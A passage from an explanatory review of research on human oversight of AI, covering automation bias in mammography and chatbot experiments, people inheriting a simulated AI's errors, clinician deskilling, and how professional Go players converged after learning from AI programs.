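| Marked only the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The cancers that the program missed were harder even for readers without marks, so both explanations are partly right. But readers with marks recalled less than half as many of the completely unmarked cancers as readers without them. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six are excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it.

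The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and readers who saw the marks recalled fewer women in every category, including healthy ones. Part of the gap may therefore exist because those readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. But reluctance alone doesn't easily explain why the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, asked which readers such a program helps and which it harms. They re-analysed a trial that had found no significant average effect, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the program's marks. They ranked the readers by how well each told cancers from healthy cases unaided, and the cancers by how many readers missed them.

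With the program's marks, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers when they had the marks. The program had failed to mark about three quarters of those harder cancers correctly. Unaided, these six readers had recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%, so a loss of 14.5 points puts the six below the others' unaided rate.

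This result is worrying because the best readers are the obvious choice for a backup, and a backup is needed on the hard cases. But it rests on only six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also classed the six as the best partly on their unaided readings in the same trial, so some may have been lucky in those readings. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck explains much of the result, because readers' discriminating ability was only weakly related to the share of cancers they found.

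### When the AI is wrong at random

An experimenter who controls when the AI is wrong can rule out that its errors simply fall on harder cases. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Each participant tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

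Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Among the 359 participants in the first experiment, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. Because the faults were random, the 14-point fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a causal effect of giving people access to faulty advice rather than none.

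Participants opened the chat on only about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the faulty ones. The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the faulty answers were mistakes many people make unaided. Under the copying model, the accuracy figures imply that people copied 46% of the correct answers and 31% of the faulty ones, including puzzles where they never opened the chat. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent.

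In another experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers, while the control group rejected 20.0%. Their accuracy with faulty advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but accuracy without the chatbot rose even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. So the money and feedback may have made people better at the puzzles without making them much less vulnerable to the chatbot. A 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people distinguished correct advice from faulty advice.

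Seven short puzzles are a narrow test of human oversight. The participants were not experts in the task, they chose whether to use the chatbot, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than most organisations would tolerate. A reviewer with case files and a duty to check them might be more careful, unless they had hundreds of cases to review each day.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

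Difficulty can explain why a person and an AI are both wrong on a question, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why the person would choose the AI's wrong answer over the others. If people choose that answer much more often after seeing the AI's advice than without it, the advice is the likely cause. The comparison with unaided people matters because some wrong answers are popular anyway, such as the tempting answers to the puzzles. This test doesn't work on yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer.

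In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that allows the comparison. The participants were 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. They were given 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the third saw plausible but misleading ones supporting a particular wrong option.

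Solan (2026), writing for the medical news site AACE Endocrine AI, reports that students in the trial were right on 21% of questions with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. The option that the misleading explanation promoted made up 70% of wrong answers in the misled group, compared with 25% in the group with no explanation.

These figures imply that the promoted option made up about 64% of all answers in the misled group and 20% in the unaided group. The advice therefore moved about 44% of answers to the promoted option, while accuracy fell by only 12 points. Most of the students it swayed would otherwise have given various other wrong answers, but with the advice they made the same error as the AI. Most of this influence would not show up in a study that only counted right and wrong answers.

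The copying model fits these results well. If students took the promoted option on 55% of questions and otherwise answered like the unaided group, they would choose it 64% of the time and be right 9.5% of the time. "Copying" here includes being persuaded by an argument, which the trial can't distinguish from simple deference.

The correct explanations barely helped, which is odd because students who copied any advice should have gained a great deal from them. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option, in which case the materials partly explain the contrast between good and bad advice. The students' very low unaided accuracy also suggests that many were guessing and had little knowledge to help them resist bad advice. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in their editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*,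 that the test setting was artificial and that no senior clinician supervised the students.

Advice can also make people's confidence a less reliable sign of who is right. In the trial, average confidence on a three-point scale rose from 1.42 to about 1.9 with either kind of explanation, and misled students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Shaw and Nave's participants were 11.7 percentage points more confident when they had access to the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were faulty.

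People's confidence can also change when their own answer doesn't. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no group that reread the images without the AI, so a second look alone might have had a similar effect.

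### Does expertise protect people?

Expertise sometimes seems to protect people from the AI's errors. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which AI explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, and the more clinical experience people had, the better they resisted bad advice.

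But another trial found that errors in AI advice did harm doctors' reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course each worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers randomly gave some of them advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those given the flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those given error-free advice.

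The difference may arise because expertise protects people mainly when it gives them a firm answer of their own. An experienced doctor may recognise a rash at once, but a faint shadow on a mammogram can leave even the best reader unsure. In a 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues argue that people who lack other reliable information may lean on a computer more than usual, even if they don't trust it, and cite readers' behaviour with difficult cancers as evidence. If so, experts checking an AI are most likely to follow it on the cases where an independent opinion would be most useful.

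### When following the AI is reasonable

Some of this deference is sensible. Shaw and Nave write that surrendering judgement to an AI is "not inherently irrational", because the AI may be better at the task. The 2009 review uses the term "normative reliance" for people who sensibly adjust to a tool's record. In the example where the AI is right on 95% of cases and the person on 80%, the person is wrong in about five of every six disagreements. The person will therefore be right more often by deferring, unless something about the case suggests that the AI has failed.

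That is a good reply when the person's job is to reach the best decision they can. A family doctor who uses a superior diagnostic program may serve patients well by usually following it. The reply doesn't work when an organisation already has the AI's answer and employs the person to check it, because a person who always gives way adds cost and delay but no information.

Their approval can also give false reassurance. If the person and the AI judge yes-or-no questions separately, with the accuracies above, both are wrong in only 1.3% of the cases where they agree. If the person copies every AI answer, the two always agree, and both are wrong in 5% of cases. An organisation that thinks its reviewers are judging separately when they are copying the AI will have about four times as many errors among its approved decisions as it expects.

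How reasonable it is to defer to a system also depends on its record. The readers who saw the program's marks in the 2004 experiment had all used it in an earlier trial, where it correctly marked about 70% of the cancers. In the new cases it marked only a third of the cancers. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, but five of them thought the marks had been more useful than before. Relying on the absence of a mark had been sensible in the first trial, and the readers had no warning that it no longer was. An organisation most needs a human check when a reliable system has deteriorated and nobody has noticed, but a person who defers because of the system's past accuracy will not catch the change.

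## Do people keep an AI's errors after it is taken away?

When advice leads people to repeat an AI's errors, having them judge some cases without the AI restores an independent judgement only if working with it has not changed how they judge alone. People may learn from what the AI gets right, but they may also pick up its errors or lose skill because they no longer practise.

Suppose again that an AI is right on 95% of cases and a person on 80%, with independent errors. The table shows how the person might perform unaided after some months with the AI. Learning cuts their error rate from 20% to 10% on the cases the AI gets right. Inheriting the AI's errors raises it from 20% to 60% on the cases the AI gets wrong. Deskilling raises it from 20% to 30% on all cases.

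| | Accuracy | φ with the AI | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before working with the AI | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| Learning only | 89.5% | 0.07 | 80% |
| Inherited error only | 78% | 0.21 | 40% |
| Deskilling only | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Learning and inherited error | 87.5% | 0.33 | 40% |

An employer who tracks accuracy would probably notice deskilling, which lowers accuracy by ten points. Inherited error lowers it by only two points, because the AI is rarely wrong, but halves the correction rate. If the person learns and inherits errors at the same time, their accuracy rises by 7.5 points, but the correction rate still halves.

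A rise in φ does not prove that someone has inherited the AI's errors, because φ rises slightly even when the person only learns. A larger share of their remaining errors then falls on cases the AI also gets wrong. Detecting inherited errors requires measuring people's accuracy on those cases.

### Repeating a simulated AI's mistake

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a made-up disease to test whether people inherit an AI's errors. Participants looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells and decided whether each sample was diseased. For some participants a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the rest a majority of light cells did. Some participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which were right for 50 of 60 samples but always wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

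In the first experiment, 85 psychology students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for the 84 without it. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, but it showed only that people follow bad advice while they can see it.

The other two experiments, each with almost 200 online participants, included a phase without the AI. In one, people who had used the AI later misclassified 18% of the samples of the type it had got wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never used it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Both groups made almost no errors on the other types.

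In the remaining experiment, everyone did the task both with and without the AI, but in different orders. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples with its advice and 33% after it was gone. Those who started alone misclassified 7%, and then 37% once they had the advice. Doing the task alone first didn't protect people from the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to.

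Vicente, Matute and colleagues repeated the test with 86 medical students in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025). In a further replication, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute moved the AI's error to the opposite samples, those with 60% dark cells. People's later errors also shifted to those samples, so the images themselves are unlikely to explain the errors.

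| Errors on the type of sample the AI always got wrong | With the AI | Afterwards, unaided | Comparison group, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment | 35% | 24% | 6% |

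(The last row covers people who had no warning that the AI could be wrong. Among those who had one, the 24% was 15%.)

People made more errors with the AI than the comparison groups did, and between 45% and 87% of these extra errors remained after the experimenters switched it off.

People may have kept making the AI's errors because they had stopped looking carefully and were slow to start again, or because they had learned a false rule. Some samples in the unaided phase help to distinguish these explanations. They had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer, and the AI had never given advice on evenly split samples. Careless people should have guessed. Instead, the medical students who had used the AI put 76% of these samples in the category that the AI had wrongly recommended for similar ones, compared with 39% for the other students. The 2023 experiments found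 the same tendency, with differences of 0.37 and 0.61 standard deviations. At least some people therefore seem to have learned a false rule and extended it to new cases.

### How far the medical students' errors overlapped with the AI's

An organisation choosing a human backup would want to know how far people's unaided errors overlap with an AI's after they have worked with it. The experiment with medical students comes closest to measuring this. The AI was off in the second phase, but we can predict what it would have answered and compare that with the students' answers.

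Students who had never used the AI would have corrected 99% of its errors, compared with 74% for those who had used it. Across all samples with a right answer, the correlation (φ) between the students and the AI was about zero for students who had not used the AI earlier and about 0.45 for those who had.

The students who had used the AI also did slightly better on the other samples, with an error rate that rounds to 0%, against 2% for the comparison group. So they had learned from the AI and also picked up its errors. Their overall accuracy was lower, about 94% against 98%, but only because a quarter of the test was samples that the AI got wrong. If such samples had made up less than about 7% of the test, they would have scored higher overall while still correcting fewer of the AI's errors.

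Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not always stop people from keeping its errors after it was taken away. In the third experiment of the 2023 study, 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. Among the medical students who used the AI, those who repeated its error most often also rated it as more helpful and more accurate, so asking people whether an AI has misled them is unlikely to identify the people who were misled.

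These experiments show that people can inherit an AI's errors, but not how often this happens at work. The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, and the whole task in the 2026 replication took about 13 minutes, so the results don't show whether the false rule would have lasted a week. The disease was fictitious, and the medical students received no feedback. A real doctor has years of other knowledge to compare with an AI's advice, and sometimes learns from a biopsy or a patient's recovery that a diagnosis was wrong. On the other hand, people could do this task almost perfectly alone, and real medical images are often much harder, which might make an AI's mistakes harder to recognise and reject.

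The effect may also depend on the AI making the same mistake repeatedly. If its errors were random, people might copy some of them at the time but wouldn't learn a false rule. In another study of systematic errors, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves. They found this in several kinds of task and with systems that included a widely used image generator.

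### Learning to diagnose lung cancer with AI

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from two preregistered field experiments at a teaching hospital in China, which used a real AI and scans from real patients. The participants were master's students in medical sciences with no experience of reading scans. After an hour's lecture, they attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases and then judged whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. Later surgery or three years of follow-up had established that half of the scans did. The AI judged 25 of the 30 correctly.

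In the first experiment, 336 students had the AI's analysis in the workshop, during the 30 diagnoses, in both or in neither. The analysis marked the suspicious growth, described its features and estimated the probability of cancer. Students who had the AI only in the workshop then diagnosed 71% of the scans correctly without help, compared with 68% for those who never had it. Students who had it only during the diagnoses got 75% right, and those who had it both times got 81%, but these figures don't show what they could do alone.

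The second experiment tested 240 new students for lasting effects on the last 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed unaided. Students who had used the AI for the first 15 scans diagnosed 88% of the last 15 correctly, compared with 78% for those who had never used it. A third group had seen the AI's markings and probabilities only in the workshop, and without the descriptions. They diagnosed 82% correctly.

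The students who used the AI in early practice clearly learned something beyond its individual answers, because the later scans were new to them. In the first experiment, the AI workshop made students' cancer diagnoses more reliable, but they also found about 5 percentage points fewer of the cancers. The evidence for that drop is weak. If the drop is real, the students might have become worse at catching cancers that an AI had missed, even though their accuracy improved.

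### Two measures of shared errors

He and colleagues also used two measures to test whether the AI made students' errors more alike.

The shared-error index measures how many others in a group made the same mistakes as each student. If a student made two errors, one shared with five others and the other with six, the student's score is 5.5. The group's index is the average of these scores, leaving out students who made no errors.

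The dependence penalty measures how much shared errors harm a group decision. He and colleagues put students into simulated committees of three, which decided by majority vote. If the members' error rates are $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ and their errors are independent, the committee's expected accuracy is

$$P = 1 - (q_1q_2 + q_1q_3 + q_2q_3 - 2q_1q_2q_3)$$

The penalty is the average of this figure minus the committees' actual accuracy. A penalty of 0.06 means that shared errors lowered the committees' accuracy by six percentage points.

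| Students diagnosing unaided | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Accuracy with independent errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no AI | 68% | 70% | 76% | 0.06 |
| First experiment, AI in training only | 71% | 73% | 80% | 0.07 |
| Second experiment, no AI | 78% | 82% | 87% | 0.05 |
| Second experiment, reduced AI in training | 82% | 86% | 92% | 0.06 |
| Second experiment, AI in early practice | 88% | 93% | 96% | 0.03 |

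(The text of the study gives 0.06 for the third row, but its results table gives 0.05.)

After AI use in early practice, both measures improved. The penalty fell to 0.03, and the shared-error index fell from 30.5 to 20.3. After AI use in training alone, the shared-error index fell slightly in both experiments, which suggests less overlap, but the penalty rose.

The index and the penalty can disagree because the index falls whenever people make fewer errors, even if the remaining errors are highly concentrated. For example, if half of all scans are easy and half are hard, students might be wrong on 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones before training, and on 5% and 50% after it. Individual accuracy rises from 60% to 72.5%, and the average share of other students who make the same mistake falls from 50% to 46%. But the penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.07, because about nine in ten of the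 remaining errors are on the hard scans, where so many students are wrong that a vote helps little.

The penalty also depends on accuracy. In the first experiment, committees were two points more accurate than individuals whether or not the students had trained with AI. The penalty rose from 0.06 to 0.07 mainly because the students trained with AI were more accurate, so their committees would have gained more if their errors had been independent. He and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test treats 5,000 simulated rounds, all using the same students and scans, as separate data. This makes small differences look more certain than they are.

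The improvement after early practice is more convincing. Those committees gained five of the eight points that independent errors would have given them, while committees of students who never had the AI gained four of nine.

Both measures compare students with other students, so neither measures how much the students' errors overlap with the AI's. That overlap matters if the students are to serve as a backup for the AI. The AI was wrong about five scans, and He and colleagues don't report how often unaided students made the same five mistakes.

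The low penalty after early practice is indirect evidence against most students having inherited the same errors from the AI. If they had, they would have had those errors in common, and the penalty would probably have risen. But the low penalty doesn't rule out widespread inheritance, because the students may have stopped making other shared errors at the same time, and the AI may have been wrong on very few of the last 15 scans.

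The results probably differ from those of the tissue experiments because the students had more to learn from the AI. People could classify the tissue samples almost perfectly from the start, so they had little to learn from the AI except its mistake. The lung scans were hard for the students, and the AI was right about most of them. Experts who start to use an AI may fall between these two groups, but no study seems to have measured how much their unaided errors overlap with the AI's before and after they use it.

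### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

Researchers studying experts have instead looked mainly for deskilling. The best-known example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel, which ran only on some days. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

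Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

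The study was observational, though, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

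Another result makes the drop harder to interpret. Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate of 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, and the AI helped as much as it had in trials, one might expect a higher rate. Perhaps the loss of skill was large enough to cancel the AI's benefit, or perhaps adenomas were less common or harder to find among the later patients.

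A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI is removed altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use.

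| Patients in whom doctors found a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, so the trial found neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using the AI on other days.

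But the Norwegian results don't exclude a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. That group's final phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary experience could have hidden some deskilling. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result "a reassuring signal", but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

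### Skills that people never develop

People who are still learning may fail to develop a skill, which also leaves an organisation without a competent backup. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 132 people solve logic puzzles, each of which involved using clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone first, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, and then alone again. The AI could reveal the correct position of one object or three, depending on the group, and participants lost a fraction of a point for each request.

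Wu and colleagues compared people who had asked the AI for help on more than 40% of the puzzles with people who had started at a similar level and never asked. In the final phase, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for the others. Light users did about as well as similar people who had not used the AI.

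People chose how much help to ask for, so the heavy users may have been less motivated or more tired by the puzzles. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a fairer test, and its results were weaker. People whose AI revealed one object did somewhat worse than people without AI in the final phase, although this could be due to chance. Those whose AI revealed three objects did about as well on average as people without AI, but the gap between stronger and weaker solvers was wider. Most participants improved during the experiment, so the heavy users seem to have learned less rather than lost an ability they already had.

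A trial by the AI company Anthropic found a similar effect among software engineers. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), 52 engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's programs.

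### Why lost skill is different from shared error

None of these studies of skill shows that people became more likely to make the same errors as the AI. The colonoscopy studies count the patients in whom a doctor found a growth, but they don't record which growths the doctors missed or whether the AI would have missed them too. If doctors had simply become less attentive, many of the growths they missed might have been ones the AI would have marked. Their errors could then have become less correlated with the AI's even as their detection rate fell.

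In the puzzle experiment, the AI's hints were always correct, so people had no AI errors to keep. The engineers' quiz scores measure what they had learned, but their mistakes were not compared with the assistant's.

The person's role determines which kind of damage matters more. Deskilling is most serious for someone on standby, who has to do the whole job when the machine stops. Scientific American describes a group of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

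Inheriting an AI's errors is more serious for a second reader than losing skill, because the reader may remain fast, confident and accurate on most cases while missing what the AI misses. Regular work without the AI could keep a skill from fading, but it may not correct inherited errors. The people in the tissue experiments repeated the AI's mistake while working without it, and they had no way of finding out that it was a mistake.

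## What happens when a whole profession learns from AI?

Most of the experiments so far followed individuals for minutes or months. Professional players of the board game Go have been learning from AI programs stronger than themselves for almost ten years, and databases record every move of their games. Chess players have had stronger machines for longer, but the change came suddenly in Go, which makes play before and after it easier to compare.

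In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Play usually starts in the corners, where generations of players worked out standard patterns, or *joseki*, that leave both sides about equally well off. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professionals could not use AlphaGo, but the program Leela became public in February 2017 and others followed. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo and try to reproduce the programs' moves.

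### Convergence in the corners

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. Before Leela, the four most common patterns made up a steady 8–13% of all those played. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never used soon accounted for 18.7%.

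The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a broader measure that adds up the squares of every pattern's share, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20, since 1 divided by the index gives the effective number of patterns.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for players in the bottom tenth. Before Leela, the two groups' choices had been about equally concentrated.

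Choi and colleagues give two reasons. A Go program recommends a move without explaining it, and stronger players are better at working out why the move is good and how to continue. The best players also had no one stronger to learn from until AI arrived. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) supports the first reason, arguing that a chess program's evaluation often has little practical value for people because a position may be good only for someone who can find a precise series of further moves.

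The players who converged most were not the ones who improved most. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves and found that after the AI's release, professionals made fewer and smaller errors and played closer to its suggestions. Players at every level improved, but the less skilled improved more. Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but AI is the most likely cause because play changed suddenly after many stable years.

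### New moves and better ones

Convergence suggests a profession that has stopped thinking for itself, but another large study points the other way. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They scored each move as

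$$\text{quality} = 100 - (W_{AI} - W_H)$$

where $W_{AI}$ is the percentage chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and $W_H$ the chance after the player's move, both as KataGo estimates them. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. After 2016, that point came sooner than expected from the earlier trend. Before strong AI, new moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

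Players did more than memorise the AI's moves. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. The professionals seem to have learned something general, like the students in He and colleagues' study, who diagnosed new lung scans better after practising with an AI.

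The two findings are compatible. A corner pattern covers a quarter of the board, and players can combine a few popular patterns in many new ways. A move can also be new when the first professional tries it and common a year later.

### Two moves or two hundred

AI's influence on Go looks small when viewed over a much longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly through Black's first move and White's reply. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Variety was lowest in 1996 and 2012, before strong AI existed, and rose moderately when AI arrived. Beheim notes that the earlier decline in variety accompanied a shift from many small communities of players to a few large ones.

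This measure can detect little of what Choi and colleagues found. Only 256 different pairs of first moves appear in the records, and eight of them account for 90% of games. Players also usually place the first two stones in different corners, before any corner pattern has begun.

Beheim's history also shows that experts and an AI can come to agree without either copying the other, because both have found good moves. Later Go programs taught themselves without any human games, yet they arrived at many openings that people already used.

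In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, which they call tension, in the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension in these games has risen toward the level in games between strong programs. But the increase began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo and its successors can't explain all of it. Simpler measures moved in a different direction. Programs in computer tournaments tend to play farther from the opponent's last move than professionals do, but since 2016 professionals have played slightly closer to it than before.

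| Study | Part of the game | What it measures | Change after strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beheim | First two moves | Variety and pace of change | Brief burst of change, then a return to earlier levels |
| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | First eight moves in a corner | Share of the most common patterns | Roughly threefold rise |
| Shin and colleagues | First 60 moves | Novelty and quality | New moves sooner, and better moves |
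| Cerioli and colleagues | First 200 moves | Tension across the board | Higher, and closer to that of programs |

AI changed how professionals play the corners but had little effect on where they begin. A player can follow fashion for eight moves and still play an original game.

### The same good moves or the same errors?

None of these results shows that professionals now make the AI's errors. Players who all come to believe a move is good will play more alike, but that removes a safeguard only if the move is actually bad.

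A rise in agreement with an AI is also a poor sign of inherited error, because harmless learning can raise agreement much more than inheriting the AI's errors does. In the earlier example of an AI that is right on 95% of questions and a person who is right on 80%, the two agree on 77% of questions at first. Agreement rises to 86.5% if the person only learns from the AI, but only to 79% if the person only inherits its errors, which halves the correction rate.

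Figures on how often players match an AI are hard to interpret, because skill raises the match rate even if nobody copies the AI. Digital Watch reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, chooses the AI's move over 37% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found similar rates in chess, where versions of the program Stockfish matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time. They matched stronger players more often, and one version agreed with good amateurs 5 percentage points more than with much weaker players.

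Most errors also occur long after the opening, where play has converged. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate, and considered only games that were still close. In games since 2016, professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to about 5–10% between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15% between moves 170 and 190. By then, no one has studied the position in advance, so a player can't repeat a memorised AI move.

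Players could still apply general habits of judgement learned from an AI to those positions. Shin and colleagues found that players also improved outside memorised sequences, which shows that lessons from AI can carry over to new situations. Mistaken lessons could carry over too. In the tissue experiments, people applied the simulated AI's false rule to samples the AI had never judged.

Choi and colleagues report that professional players now spend less time on standard patterns and more on the later, less predictable part of the game. If AI now does some of the work of preparing openings, players may have more attention for the positions where they make most of their errors.

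### Why game records can't yet answer the question

The main obstacle is that researchers use an AI to decide which moves are errors. Under the quality formula above, a player who chooses KataGo's preferred move always scores 100, even when KataGo is wrong. If the whole profession adopted one of KataGo's mistakes, the data would show an improvement. The correction rate can't be calculated, because an AI's preferred moves never count as errors when the same AI is used to identify them.

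Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that KataGo may favour programs built like itself and that some arrangements of stones systematically mislead programs of this kind. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program that beat KataGo with moves even a middling human player could counter, so people don't share all of KataGo's errors.

A proper test would start with positions where a more reliable method has shown the AI's usual judgement to be wrong. One possible source is KataGo Books, a collection of analysed small-board openings that records positions KataGo misjudged in ordinary analysis but assessed correctly after a deeper search. Beheim points out that exact best play can be worked out in some endgames, which would remove the need for an AI to judge the moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) gives a reason to prefer such positions: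 labelling people's chess errors by a program's evaluations mixes the player's mistakes with the program's peculiarities.

Researchers could then compare how professionals handled these positions before and after they began training with AI. Two results would indicate inherited error:

- Players find the right move less often where the AI is wrong, even though they have improved elsewhere.
- When players choose a wrong move, it is more often the same wrong move that the AI prefers.

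The second result would be especially informative in Go, where a player usually has dozens of wrong moves to choose from. Program updates offer another test. If a new version rejects a move that an older one recommended, researchers could check whether professionals had adopted it from the older version and how long they kept playing it.

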